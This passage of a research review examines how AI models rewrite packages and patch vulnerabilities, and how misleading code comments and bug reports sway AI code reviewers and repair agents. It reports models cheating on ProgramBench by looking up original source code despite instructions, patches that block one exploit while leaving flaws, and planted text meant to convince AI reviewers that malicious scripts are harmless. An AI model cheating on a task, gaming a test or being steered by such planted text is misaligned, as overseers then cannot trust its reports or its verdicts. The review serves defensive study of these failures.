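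The case study of a web-address shortener has a similar problem. The seven imports it lists as ones Conjure could replace all belong to Python's standard library, which comes with the language, so replacing them would not remove any outside supplier. One of them provides SHA-256, a method for computing digital fingerprints of data, and the paper says elsewhere that the model cannot write SHA-256 reliably.

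A specification can also leave out details that users of the old package depend on. Ding and Stevens, who rebuilt Python libraries with AI help, required each specification to be final before the model wrote any code. A separate model session then wrote tests from the specification without seeing the new code, so that the tests would not repeat the code's mistakes. They also ran the new modules against human-written tests that the model had not seen.

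The results depended heavily on how detailed the specification was. A module for YAML, a standardised format for settings files, passed all 67 of the human-written tests, and one for the Markdown text format passed 80 of 110. A module for retrying failed operations passed only 7 of 36, and one for locking files passed none of 13. The specifications for these last two modules allowed different function names and ways of calling the functions, so the new modules followed their specifications but could not directly replace the old ones. Ding and Stevens found that adding detail to a specification improved compatibility more than switching to a stronger model.

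### Evidence from stronger models

No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated Lexo's removal test with a stronger model. The closest follow-up is Singla and Davis's JavaScript trial, which did not include malicious packages. The projects in that trial still passed all but 157 of their 64,634 original checks.

The method in *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems* (Singla, 2026) also lacked Lexo's separation between old and new code. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had access to the source code of the package it was replacing. Its instructions were to reproduce only the behaviour that the project needed, which should leave out much hidden code. But they did not mention malicious code, and an agent that can read the source can also copy a harmful passage that looks necessary. The trial is good evidence that a strong model can write working replacements,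 but it doesn't show whether those replacements would be free of malicious code.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tested whether nine models could rebuild 200 much larger programs, with a median length of 8,635 lines. The models could run each program and read its documentation but could not see its source code. In May 2026, no model passed every test for any program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Newer models have since come out and would probably score higher, but these scores suggest that Lexo's results on small functions did not carry over to whole programs at that time.

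The same study shows how easily the separation can fail. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked internet access and let the models run each program's file but not read it. When they gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks. In most of the flagged runs, the model had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

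Most packages that an organisation might want to regenerate have public source code. If the rewriting agent can go online, telling it not to look at the original code is weak protection, so the organisation has to block access to that code.

A model may also remember source code from its training. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring the models to write in a different programming language from the original. Two Claude models scored noticeably lower, three GPT models scored 4.2% higher, and the rest barely changed. Recall may therefore have helped some models, but changing the language also affected how well they could program, so the test does not separate the two effects.

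## Experiments on repairing and improving flawed code

AI models can usually stop a known attack on flawed code, but they much less often repair the flaw completely without changing anything else. In repair experiments, a benign model with access to the source code patches an honest mistake that somebody has already found. This is easier than sanitizing, because the model is told that something is wrong and usually has some information about where.

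### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, researchers at the password manager company 1Password published a test of this kind that soon became controversial. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, repair six serious vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects.

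The six vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the Exim mail server, the messaging system ActiveMQ, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Spring AI, a library for adding AI features to Java programs. All became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet said the researchers chose recent flaws because many earlier studies used flaws that were 6 to 18 months old, and a model may have seen the official fixes for those in its training data. The researchers also picked flaws whose official fixes were complicated and changed several files, functions or paths through the program.

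The researchers combined three ways of working with nine prompts and ran each combination 20 times, so each model wrote 540 patches for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. In the first mode, the model had to write its patch without building or running the program. In the second, it could check its patch with a validator and revise it. In the third, it could explore freely. The prompts varied in style, in how much information they gave about the flaw, and in whether that information was true. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

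The two models also did the grading. Each graded its own patches, in a fresh session, and those of the other model, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

- 26.0% of the patches removed the vulnerability without adding another or wrongly changing what the program did.
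- 20.1% removed it without adding another, but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

Many of the successful patches were also fragile. In more than a third of the patches in the first two groups, the model blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Spring AI, for instance, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the text before it reached the component. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version that cannot do anything dangerous, whatever text it receives.

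Guidance that the researchers had verified raised the share of clean fixes only from 26% to 31%. A wrong account of the cause or of the right fix lowered the share to 15%. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, models often followed wrong instructions even when the results of running the program contradicted them. The most detailed prompts raised the success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% on a looser measure that apparently ignored changes in behaviour, but they did little to stop the models from adding new vulnerabilities.

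### What happened with Copy Fail

Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel that allowed someone with an ordinary account to take control of the whole computer. Developers introduced it in 2017 when they sped up part of the kernel's encryption code by letting it write its output over its input. According to Xint, the security company that found the flaw with AI assistance, the official fix undoes that change. Input and output have separate memory again, and the encryption code can write only to the user's own buffer.

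The official fix contained a new off-by-one error, in which code counts one too many or one too few. The kernel's maintainers corrected it in their next change, but FLAWED had given the graders the uncorrected version as the model answer. A patch could therefore stop Copy Fail, contain the same error, and match the model answer.

The error appeared in 129 of 400 GPT-5.5 patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches, and the AI graders noticed it in 24 of these 248. The FLAWED paper reports these counts, but 1Password's summary omits them. They drew attention through flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post that accuses the company of deliberate deception. The accusation goes well beyond the evidence, since the researchers had published the problem themselves. The counts are among the most solid results in the study, because the researchers compared the patches with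 the corrected kernel code instead of relying on the AI graders.

The overall rate of new vulnerabilities in FLAWED is therefore too low. The paper reports 4.5%. Adding the 224 patches that the graders missed would bring it to about 8%:

$$0.045 + \frac{224}{6{,}080} \approx 0.082$$

The reported rate of clean fixes is probably too high for at least one of the other vulnerabilities, the Chrome flaw. This was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved this mistake into a function that runs later, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

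An organisation's review gate could fail in the same way. If one model writes a patch and another compares it with a trusted reference, the gate will accept any mistake in the reference. Even without a faulty reference, the graders agreed with human reviewers in 87.7% of cases on whether the old flaw was gone, but in only 70.5% on whether the patch had added a new one.

### The reply from Trail of Bits

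In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a detailed reply calling the 26% figure misleading. The firm has a stake in the argument because it runs Patch the Planet, a joint project with OpenAI that uses AI agents to fix open-source software, and the FLAWED paper had criticised one of the project's patches. But Trail of Bits used 1Password's published data in its analysis, so others can check it.

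Two of the nine prompts told the model to apply a wrong fix, and these produced 22% of the patches. The mode in which models could not build or run anything produced 36% of the patches. Few developers would deliberately work under either condition. GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude at high, which were the defaults but not the highest settings available. The researchers also selected six difficult flaws, so the average is weak evidence about everyday repairs. The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% for one flaw to 60% for another, so a different six could have given a very different result. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average at about nine percentage points.

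The firm also found that the instructions conflicted with the grading. When the model had an exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw) to test against, it was instructed to stop once its patch defeated that exploit. The graders then looked for other ways to reach the same flaw. This makes the test an unfair measure of what the models can do, but quite a realistic warning for people who run automated pipelines, since "work until the test passes" is a natural instruction to give an agent.

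Trail of Bits then reanalysed the patches from trials in which the model could run code and had not received a wrong fix. Of these 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit 1Password had supplied.

The difference between 26% and 86% comes only partly from leaving out the unfair trials. About 1,580 of the 6,080 patches were clean fixes according to the graders. Suppose that every one of them came from the 3,067 trials that Trail of Bits considered fair, and that the models failed in all the others. The clean-fix rate in the fair trials would then be

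$$\frac{0.26 \times 6{,}080}{3{,}067} \approx 0.52$$

Even on the most generous assumption, around half of these patches were clean fixes by the study's own grading, while 86% blocked the exploit. Most of the remaining gap exists because the two sides counted different things. Grading errors may explain some of it, but they went in both directions.

Each side has conceded something. 1Password now acknowledges that the constraints it chose may have limited what the models could produce, and suggests testing whether stronger verification changes the results. Trail of Bits states that blocking the supplied exploit does not prove that a repair is complete. It also accepts the criticism of its own patch for a memory flaw in the web server freenginx. The patch, which an agent wrote under an engineer's direction, left one vulnerable path open and added a new crash.

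The freenginx maintainer rejected that patch and wrote another, which closed all three vulnerable paths but caused the same new crash. Neither FLAWED nor the reply properly compares models with human programmers, but Trail of Bits offers some figures from its consulting work. Between 2024 and 2026, its clients submitted first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities the firm had reported, and 283 of those fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. The developers knew their own software, had a detailed report and expected a review. They were also fixing ordinary findings, whereas FLAWED's six flaws were selected for their difficulty, so comparing 12.5% with FLAWED's 53.9% would exaggerate the difference between people and models.

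### Blocking an exploit and repairing a flaw

A patch can block an exploit without fully repairing the flaw, by rejecting that particular input, stopping the program just before it crashes, or removing the feature altogether. A full repair must prevent any input from triggering the flaw while still handling legitimate inputs correctly. Testing a patch against a single exploit checks only one harmful input and doesn't check whether legitimate inputs still work.

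*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers began with an existing set of 300 C and C++ repair tasks, where a repair succeeds if one supplied input no longer crashes the program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. The researchers suspected that this score was inflated and found two reasons why.

On average, about a quarter of the patches from the tested agents closely resembled the original developers' fix, and in some cases the agents may have recalled it from memory. The agents also tended to patch the place where the program crashed. When a program crashes, it can list the functions that were running at the time. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had made their fix outside that list. In 64% of these, the agent still edited a function on the list, and its patches passed the test.

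A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how a patch like this can go wrong. The mruby compiler turns a program into instructions, which a virtual machine then runs. If a function receives many arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left them unpacked, and the virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

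The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, so someone who tested only the original exploit would have recorded a successful repair. But other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and had no such check, so similar programs could still trigger the flaw. And if the first argument happened to be a list, the check passed and the program continued with the wrong arguments, without any warning.

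For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues selected 213 flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that an agent could not copy a remembered fix. They tested every patch in three stages, starting with the supplied exploit. They then ran more crashing inputs generated by fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on many varied inputs. Finally, they ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests, and compared the results with those of a correctly repaired version.

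The three best of the 11 agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the researchers tested the patches against only the original exploit. Testing against the additional exploits as well lowered their scores to between 75% and 82%. When the patched program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs, they solved roughly half. No agent solved more than 59% of the tasks, and all 11 failed on 67 of the 213. Wheeler notes this in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* when he advises developers not to assume that AI can fix every vulnerability. Spending more on each attempt did not help beyond a certain point.

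| Experiment | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLAWED, all trials | No vulnerability left or added, behaviour otherwise unchanged | 26% |
| FLAWED, all trials | No vulnerability left or added, other behaviour may change | 46% |
| FLAWED, trials that Trail of Bits kept | Supplied exploit blocked | 86% |
| PatchBench, top three agents | Supplied exploit blocked | Over 97% |
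| PatchBench, top three agents | Additional exploits blocked as well | 75–82% |
| PatchBench, top three agents | Exploits blocked and normal behaviour preserved | About half |

PatchBench supports 1Password's general point with better methods. Its final verdicts come from running the programs rather than asking models, and it includes no prompts with bad advice. It also covers many more flaws but, like FLAWED, concentrates on hard cases. Many real vulnerabilities need only a change of a line or two where the program crashes, and agents very likely do better on those.

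Its checks can still miss errors, as any test on a sample of inputs can. Shen and colleagues cite a study of patches that two AI systems wrote for tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and fix flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 16% to 38% were wrong. Benchmark designers have known for a while that testing a patch against a single exploit is a weak check. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) already added fuzzing and differential testing. Its differential testing runs the program with the AI's patch and the program with the developers' verified fix on the same inputs, then compares what they do.

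### How fast repair is improving

The clearest comparison over time uses the same AI Cyber Challenge tasks. They contain 63 hand-planted vulnerabilities, so the models could not have learned the fixes from old bug reports. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly patched 33 of them (52%). Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the test in early 2026, and the best agents correctly patched about 45 (71%).

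People judged whether these patches were correct, which is more reliable than testing them against one exploit. Checking by hand is slow, so Team Atlanta ran each agent only once, and a few of the additional successes may have been luck. Still, an increase of 12 in 63 is large for about a year. The models have improved again since then, so repeating FLAWED today would probably give a figure higher than 26%.

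PatchBench gives reason not to expect too much from this trend alone. It appeared in September 2026 and included a newer model than either of the two in FLAWED, yet the top agents still failed about half its tasks. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly. But PatchBench's agents scored nearly perfectly on the older test, which checks a patch against a single exploit. They still need to improve at finding the real cause and preserving normal behaviour, which that test hardly measures.

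### What happened in real projects

Laboratory tests usually end when the model produces a patch, but Trail of Bits has also tracked whether maintainers accepted its Patch the Planet submissions. By 14 September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 submissions, merging 126 (68%) and closing 60. They explicitly rejected only 4 of the 60 on technical grounds. Most of the others had been superseded by other work or did not fit the project's policies or scope.

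Of the 126 merged submissions, 91 had no visible change to the security fix. In another 33, the maintainers or the team revised the fix or extended it to cover more cases, and the records for the last 2 were unclear. About a quarter of the accepted patches therefore needed more security work after an agent had written them and an engineer had checked them. Trail of Bits adds that a maintainer's acceptance does not prove a patch is correct.

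The firm also searched about 33,500 later changes to these projects for fixes to problems its patches had caused. It found at least ten functional bugs, four problems with building, testing or releasing the software, and one slowdown. None was an exploitable vulnerability, though some were related to security. In go-jose, a library for encrypted and signed messages, the agent's patch fixed a crash but exposed an older gap in the checks, so the library could accept an encrypted message whose key was the wrong length for its stated method. A later patch added the missing check.

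This is encouraging for supervised use, but it is weaker evidence about an unsupervised gate, because engineers directed the agents and project maintainers reviewed the results. The search could also find only problems that somebody had already noticed and corrected, and many of the patches were just a few months old.

### Changing code that had no known flaw

All the studies so far start with a known flaw, but a gate that rewrites every outside package would mostly receive sound ones. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) reports an experiment closer to this situation.

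The researchers began with ten short C and Java programs for security-sensitive jobs such as storing passwords, handling files and checking users' permissions. Several static analysers and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities in them. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve each program, then to keep improving its own output, for ten rounds in total with nobody correcting the code in between. They did this with four styles of prompt, producing 400 versions of the programs.

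The study's best-known result is that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the original programs supposedly had none, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The baseline may be the first round, but the paper's summary does not give it. The average counts are more useful. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

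| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster code or lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The prompts for new features produced the most vulnerabilities, but adding features is the task least like sanitizing. A program that gains new ways to log in has more places for mistakes, whoever writes it. Making code faster is closer to refactoring, and it produced the most critical flaws. In one series, GPT-4o started with a program that managed memory safely and removed a bounds check in the first round to make it faster. By the seventh round, it had written its own system for reusing memory, which had several use-after-free errors.

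The security prompts matter most because they resemble what an organisation would ask of a gate. They led to far fewer vulnerabilities than the other prompts, but still introduced 38 across ten programs over ten rounds, almost four per program, in code that had started out clean. The model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions, or used methods that experts no longer consider safe. It also added layers of protection that did not fit together properly. A model told to find security problems may change something even when it should leave the code alone, and the experiment did not give it the option of making no changes.

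These numbers are uncertain because the researchers relied heavily on static analysers, which miss some flaws and flag some sound code. They also reviewed the code by hand, but the totals don't separate those findings from the analysers' warnings. Longer and more complicated code also tends to produce more warnings, and the programs grew. The vulnerability count rose by an average of 14.3% for every 10% increase in complexity. Some of that increase is surely real, because complicated code contains more mistakes, but some may come from the analysers.

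The effective sample is also smaller than 400, because all the versions descend from ten programs and a flaw that appears in round two can remain until round ten. Nobody measured how human programmers would have changed the same code over ten rounds of vague requests. Shukla and colleagues deliberately left people out and describe their setup as a worst case. A real gate would normally rewrite a package once per release, not ten times in a row, so the first-round average of 2.1 is more relevant than the later averages.

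Finally, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and did much worse than GPT-5 mini in the Lexo experiments. Current models would probably remove fewer bounds checks and write better encryption code, so the exact numbers are out of date. The more lasting finding is that asking a model to improve sound code can make the code less safe, and the person asking gets no sign of this.

The repair studies give a rough idea of how often newer models add flaws, although they measured this on code that was already broken. In FLAWED, 4.5% of patches added flaws, or about 8% counting the Copy Fail errors that the graders missed. This rate may well be acceptable for a package with a known, serious vulnerability. Out of 1,000 such packages, a model with FLAWED's results would fix at least 460 and add new vulnerabilities to between 45 and 82.

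The same model would do badly as a gate for packages in general. In the earlier hypothetical example, 1,000 packages contained one backdoor and 50 old flaws that nobody had reported. If the model found those flaws by itself and fixed 46% of them, it would remove 23 old flaws and perhaps the backdoor, but add 45 to 82 new flaws. That assumption is optimistic, because in FLAWED the model was told what to look for. The packages would be less safe after the rewrite unless the backdoor was more than about 20 times as harmful as an ordinary flaw.

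The true rate for sound code could be much lower than in FLAWED, whose patches were unusually complicated, or higher, because a full rewrite changes far more lines than a patch does. Patch the Planet's 126 merged submissions are too few to show that the rate is below the break-even rate in the example, which was 1.09% when the rewriter removed 10 old flaws. Even if Trail of Bits had searched all 126 thoroughly for vulnerabilities and found none, a true rate of up to 2.4% would be compatible with that result.

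Patches can also change how the code behaves. A fifth of the patches in FLAWED fixed the vulnerability but broke something unrelated. In PatchBench, around a third of the top agents' patches that withstood the additional exploits failed on harmless inputs or the project's tests. A team with an urgent vulnerability may accept a patch that rejects a few valid inputs for a week, but if the package had nothing wrong with it, the team gets the same breakage without any security benefit.

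## Experiments with misleading comments in the code

In the most direct test so far, misleading comments hardly changed how often AI models found flaws in short programs. The results are less reassuring when the code is a malicious script, when attackers adapt their text to the model, or when the model rewrites code instead of judging it.

### Why comments can affect a model

A compiler discards comments, but a language model receives the whole file as one sequence of text and predicts its answer from all of it. It can learn in training to treat comments differently from code, but nothing forces it to ignore them.

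Comments are also often worth reading. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale et al., 2026) gives the example of a line of Python that sorts a list of words. The line is correct only if the programmer wanted capital letters to affect the order, which the code alone doesn't show. In the paper's experiment, two kinds of model trained to repair Java code were up to three times as accurate when the code had comments. That is a best case, because another model wrote the comments from the corrected code.

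### Thornton's test of eight models

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether false comments can stop a model from noticing a vulnerability. Thornton wrote 100 programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known vulnerability. Most were 15 to 60 lines long.

The code stayed the same while the comments varied across eight conditions. One version had no comments, one had accurate comments, one had neutral comments, and one had comments that subtly misdescribed the code. The other four had comments written to make a reviewer overlook the flaw, and three of these were more elaborate than the fourth. Eight models reviewed the programs in 9,366 trials. A trial counted as a success if the model's answer contained a keyword for the right type of vulnerability.

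The three elaborate conditions covered only 30 of the programs. The three open-source models were tested only on the versions with no comments and the versions with the simpler deceptive comments. The table compares these two conditions for all eight models.

| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with deceptive comments | Found only without | Found only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
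| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Thornton tested whether newly missed flaws outnumbered newly detected ones by more than chance would explain, counting only the programs on which a model's result changed. Llama's result changed on 23 programs, for example, with 12 flaws newly missed and 11 newly detected. Each model reviewed each version only once per prompt, so much of the change may be random variation in its answers.

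An experiment on 100 programs could give a non-significant result even if misleading comments truly reduced detection by a few percentage points. If the comments made a model miss five flaws it had caught without them, and catch none it had missed, the p-value would be $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$, above the usual 5% threshold. A loss of that size would matter little to a team using the model as one reviewer among several, but more to an organisation using it to decide which code to accept.

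The five commercial models had 14 such losses between them, and three models missed the same Java program once it had deceptive comments. When Thornton told the models to treat all comments as untrusted, the losses fell to 4. They fell only to 10 with a prompt that made the models follow a fixed procedure for tracing data through the program.

The elaborate comments had almost no effect on detection when results were compared on the same programs. They at first seemed to raise it by 2 to 11 percentage points, but Thornton traced most of this to the choice of programs. Without comments, the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in the 30 programs chosen for elaborate comments and 90.5% in the other 70.

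Thornton concludes that hard-to-detect flaws are a bigger problem than deceptive comments. Regardless of the comments, several models missed flaws that depend on the timing of two operations or on how several Java access rules combine. The open-source models missed 28% to 47% of all flaws even in code with no comments. The experiment did not measure false alarms, because every program contained a flaw.

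### Thornton's tests of defences

Thornton then tried four defences on four of the commercial models, in 4,646 further trials.

| Defence | Flaws found | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | – |
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 30% |
| Review with and without comments, then combine the findings | 96.1% | 35% |
| Give the model a static analyser's warnings | 96.9% | 47% |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0% |

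Small differences in this table mean little because the figures cannot all come from the same set of trials. The detection rate rose by 2.6 points when the model was warned about suspicious comments, even though the warning did not help it catch anything it had missed before.

Thornton advises against removing comments, arguing that this hurt weaker models by taking away helpful context. The evidence for this is thin. When comments were removed, detection rose for Claude and GPT-5.2, fell by one point for Sonar Pro, and fell from 93% to 89% for DeepSeek Chat. But DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on uncommented code in the main experiment, where Thornton found that the same four-point gap was not statistically significant. The comments removed in these trials were meant to deceive, so one would not expect them to provide helpful context. They may have helped by accident, if mentioning a type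 of flaw drew the model's attention to it.

Thornton had checked in advance that a static analyser could detect every flaw in the set, so the analyser's warnings pointed to the right answer more reliably than they would in practice. An organisation could have caught these flaws with the analyser alone. Backdoors written to get past such tools would usually produce no warning to pass on.

An analyser's notes can also be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models from four vendors on pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, accompanied by an analyser's notes that were sometimes false. False notes saying that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, but false notes saying that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. This may be because, judging by their answers, the models usually looked for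 a check and found it when told it was missing, but often didn't look when told it was present.

Thornton's hints were all warnings, so this defence would probably still work with a few false ones. People who build a gate should be much more careful about letting it pass on a tool's claims that code is safe. Comments written to hide a flaw are claims of this kind too, although they mostly failed to mislead Thornton's models.

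Liu and Gao also found that better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. One way of presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Having the model check each note in a separate step worked better, raising DeepSeek Chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%, though a second model's smaller gain was not statistically significant.

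### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a case from real use. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs called Workers on its large internet network, and it uses AI to look for abusive ones. In March 2026, its researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of text meant to persuade AI reviewers that the script was harmless.

The researchers then added this kind of text to 100 scripts they already knew were malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or other secrets, and about a third relayed internet traffic. Seven models classified different versions of each script as malicious or benign, in 18,400 calls. Cloudflare does not name the models, but describes three as frontier systems and four as faster and cheaper.

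The effect depended heavily on the model. With 20 added comments, one of the cheaper models detected 67% of the scripts, down from 90%, while another improved from 65% to 75%. The three frontier models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more. At 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had originally, apparently because so many reassuring comments looked suspicious.

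In Cloudflare's best-known finding, average detection was 67.3% for the original scripts but 53.3% when the added comments made up less than 1% of the file. Cloudflare takes this as a sign that a small amount of misleading text works best. However, file size may explain the difference, because the same number of comments is a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files anyway.

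| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 20 added comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, the comments changed the detection rate by −7 to +5 points. If each group is weighted by its number of scripts, average detection is about 67% both with and without the comments. Much of the drop to 53.3% therefore probably comes from file size. The largest scripts were mostly legitimate library code with a few malicious lines, and some were too long for a model to read in full.

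This matters for outside packages because developers often ship JavaScript as one large file with its libraries included. Some of the frontier models also failed to return a usable verdict on scripts with a very large number of comments. A gate has to treat a missing verdict as a rejection, or an attacker could get code through by confusing the model without persuading it that the code is safe.

Like Thornton's set, Cloudflare's contained no harmless code. A model that labeled every script malicious would have scored 100%, so a rise in detection may partly mean that the model became more likely to flag any script, harmful or not.

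### Why the results differ

The two studies' average results differ less than their headline findings. Neither study found that comments written in advance had much effect across all models. The main exception is the cheaper model in Cloudflare's test that lost 23 points, a much bigger drop than any in Thornton's.

The models' different tasks may explain part of the difference. Thornton's models looked for a familiar type of mistake, and the few dozen lines they were given contained the evidence, so a comment that denied the mistake contradicted code they could read. Cloudflare's models had to decide whether a script was abusive, which depends on its purpose as well as its code. A script that relays traffic may be a legitimate tool or a way to get around someone's rules, so a false statement about its purpose is harder to check.

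The studies also differ in file size. A third of Cloudflare's scripts were over 3 MB, while Thornton's programs were about a page long. In a large file, a model may never examine the lines that would prove the comment wrong.

Both studies used fixed text, which Thornton lists as a limitation because a real attacker could try again after a failure. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested attackers who adapt to a detector's answers. These attackers flipped most of the correct verdicts, usually even when the detectors were told to distrust comments. The most effective defence was a filter that ran before the detector and removed comments that the visible code could not confirm. An attacker who targets a gate can often practise like this, because anyone can buy access to the same commercial models. Thornton's result is therefore good evidence about careless or one-off deception, but weak evidence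 about a determined attacker.

### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, while Thornton advises against it. Neither gives strong evidence. Cloudflare reports no results for scripts with all their comments removed, and Thornton's evidence comes mainly from one model.

Other experiments show more clearly how removing comments can make flaws harder to diagnose. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) examines software that moves assets between blockchains and reports that keeping the original comments raised correct diagnoses of planted flaws from 24% to 60%. The gain came mostly from cases where the comments revealed which check was missing. Comments help in this way when honest programmers have documented what their code should do, but someone who plants a backdoor is unlikely to leave such a clue. Removing comments should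 therefore do less harm when the aim is to find deliberate sabotage.

Removing comments may do more harm when a model rewrites code than when it only reads it. A comment may be the only explanation for an odd-looking check in old code, and without it a model asked to tidy the code may be more likely to remove the check.

Filtering comments, rather than removing them all, can keep explanations that match the code. But the filter may itself be a model, which an attacker can also try to mislead. Another option is to review the code twice, once with comments and once without. In Thornton's trials this found 96.1% of the flaws, at twice the cost. A flaw found in either review should count, so that a reassuring comment cannot cancel a warning from the review without comments.

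Function and variable names can still mislead a model after comments are removed, so Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones. Information from outside the file also affects the model's verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code the same and varied the stated author, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier scan. Verdicts shifted in all eight models tested. The wording of the task had the largest average effect, followed by the earlier result and then the author's reputation. These cues mostly changed how readily the models called code vulnerable, without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A gate should therefore hide the author's identity and earlier verdicts from the model where it can, and use the same task wording for every package.

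### Misleading text in code repair

The experiments with misleading text described so far all tested models that judge code. Two studies from 2026 tested models that change code, and both had worse results.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, gave coding agents misleading bug reports. They produced five reports for each of 150 real Python repair tasks. Across three models, an average of 51.7% of attempts ended in a patch that passed the project's tests but contained a new vulnerability. The agents fixed the original bugs about as often as with honest reports, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

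The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 cases in which all three models had failed. It produced a working but insecure patch in 85.4% of them. Trad and colleagues suggest that stronger coding models may be easier to mislead because they follow instructions better. The test cannot show this, since it included only cases that the other three models had already failed.

Checks on the finished patches missed many vulnerabilities. The better of two static analysers flagged 32% to 40% of the insecure patches that had passed the tests. AI judges given the bug report, the patch and the analyser's findings classified 66% of cases correctly on average, and the best judge reached 76%.

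These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary gate, because the researchers kept only bug reports that had already misled another model while they were building the test. A repair agent is also supposed to carry out the request in a bug report, whereas a comment in a package is only part of the material it works on. The danger is greatest if an organisation lets its agent read a package's public bug reports, which strangers can write.

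Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested comments more directly in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. One of the systems they examined was PromSec, which has GPT-3.5 rewrite insecure code repeatedly until a static analyser stops reporting problems. They compared its results on the original tasks with its results on two altered versions, one with comments that gave bad security advice and one with comments that were only less formal.

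| Comments | Rated secure by the analyser CodeQL | Did not work | Secure and working, according to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| Bad security advice | 99.4% | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| Less formal wording | 99.6% | 76.0% | 4.8% |

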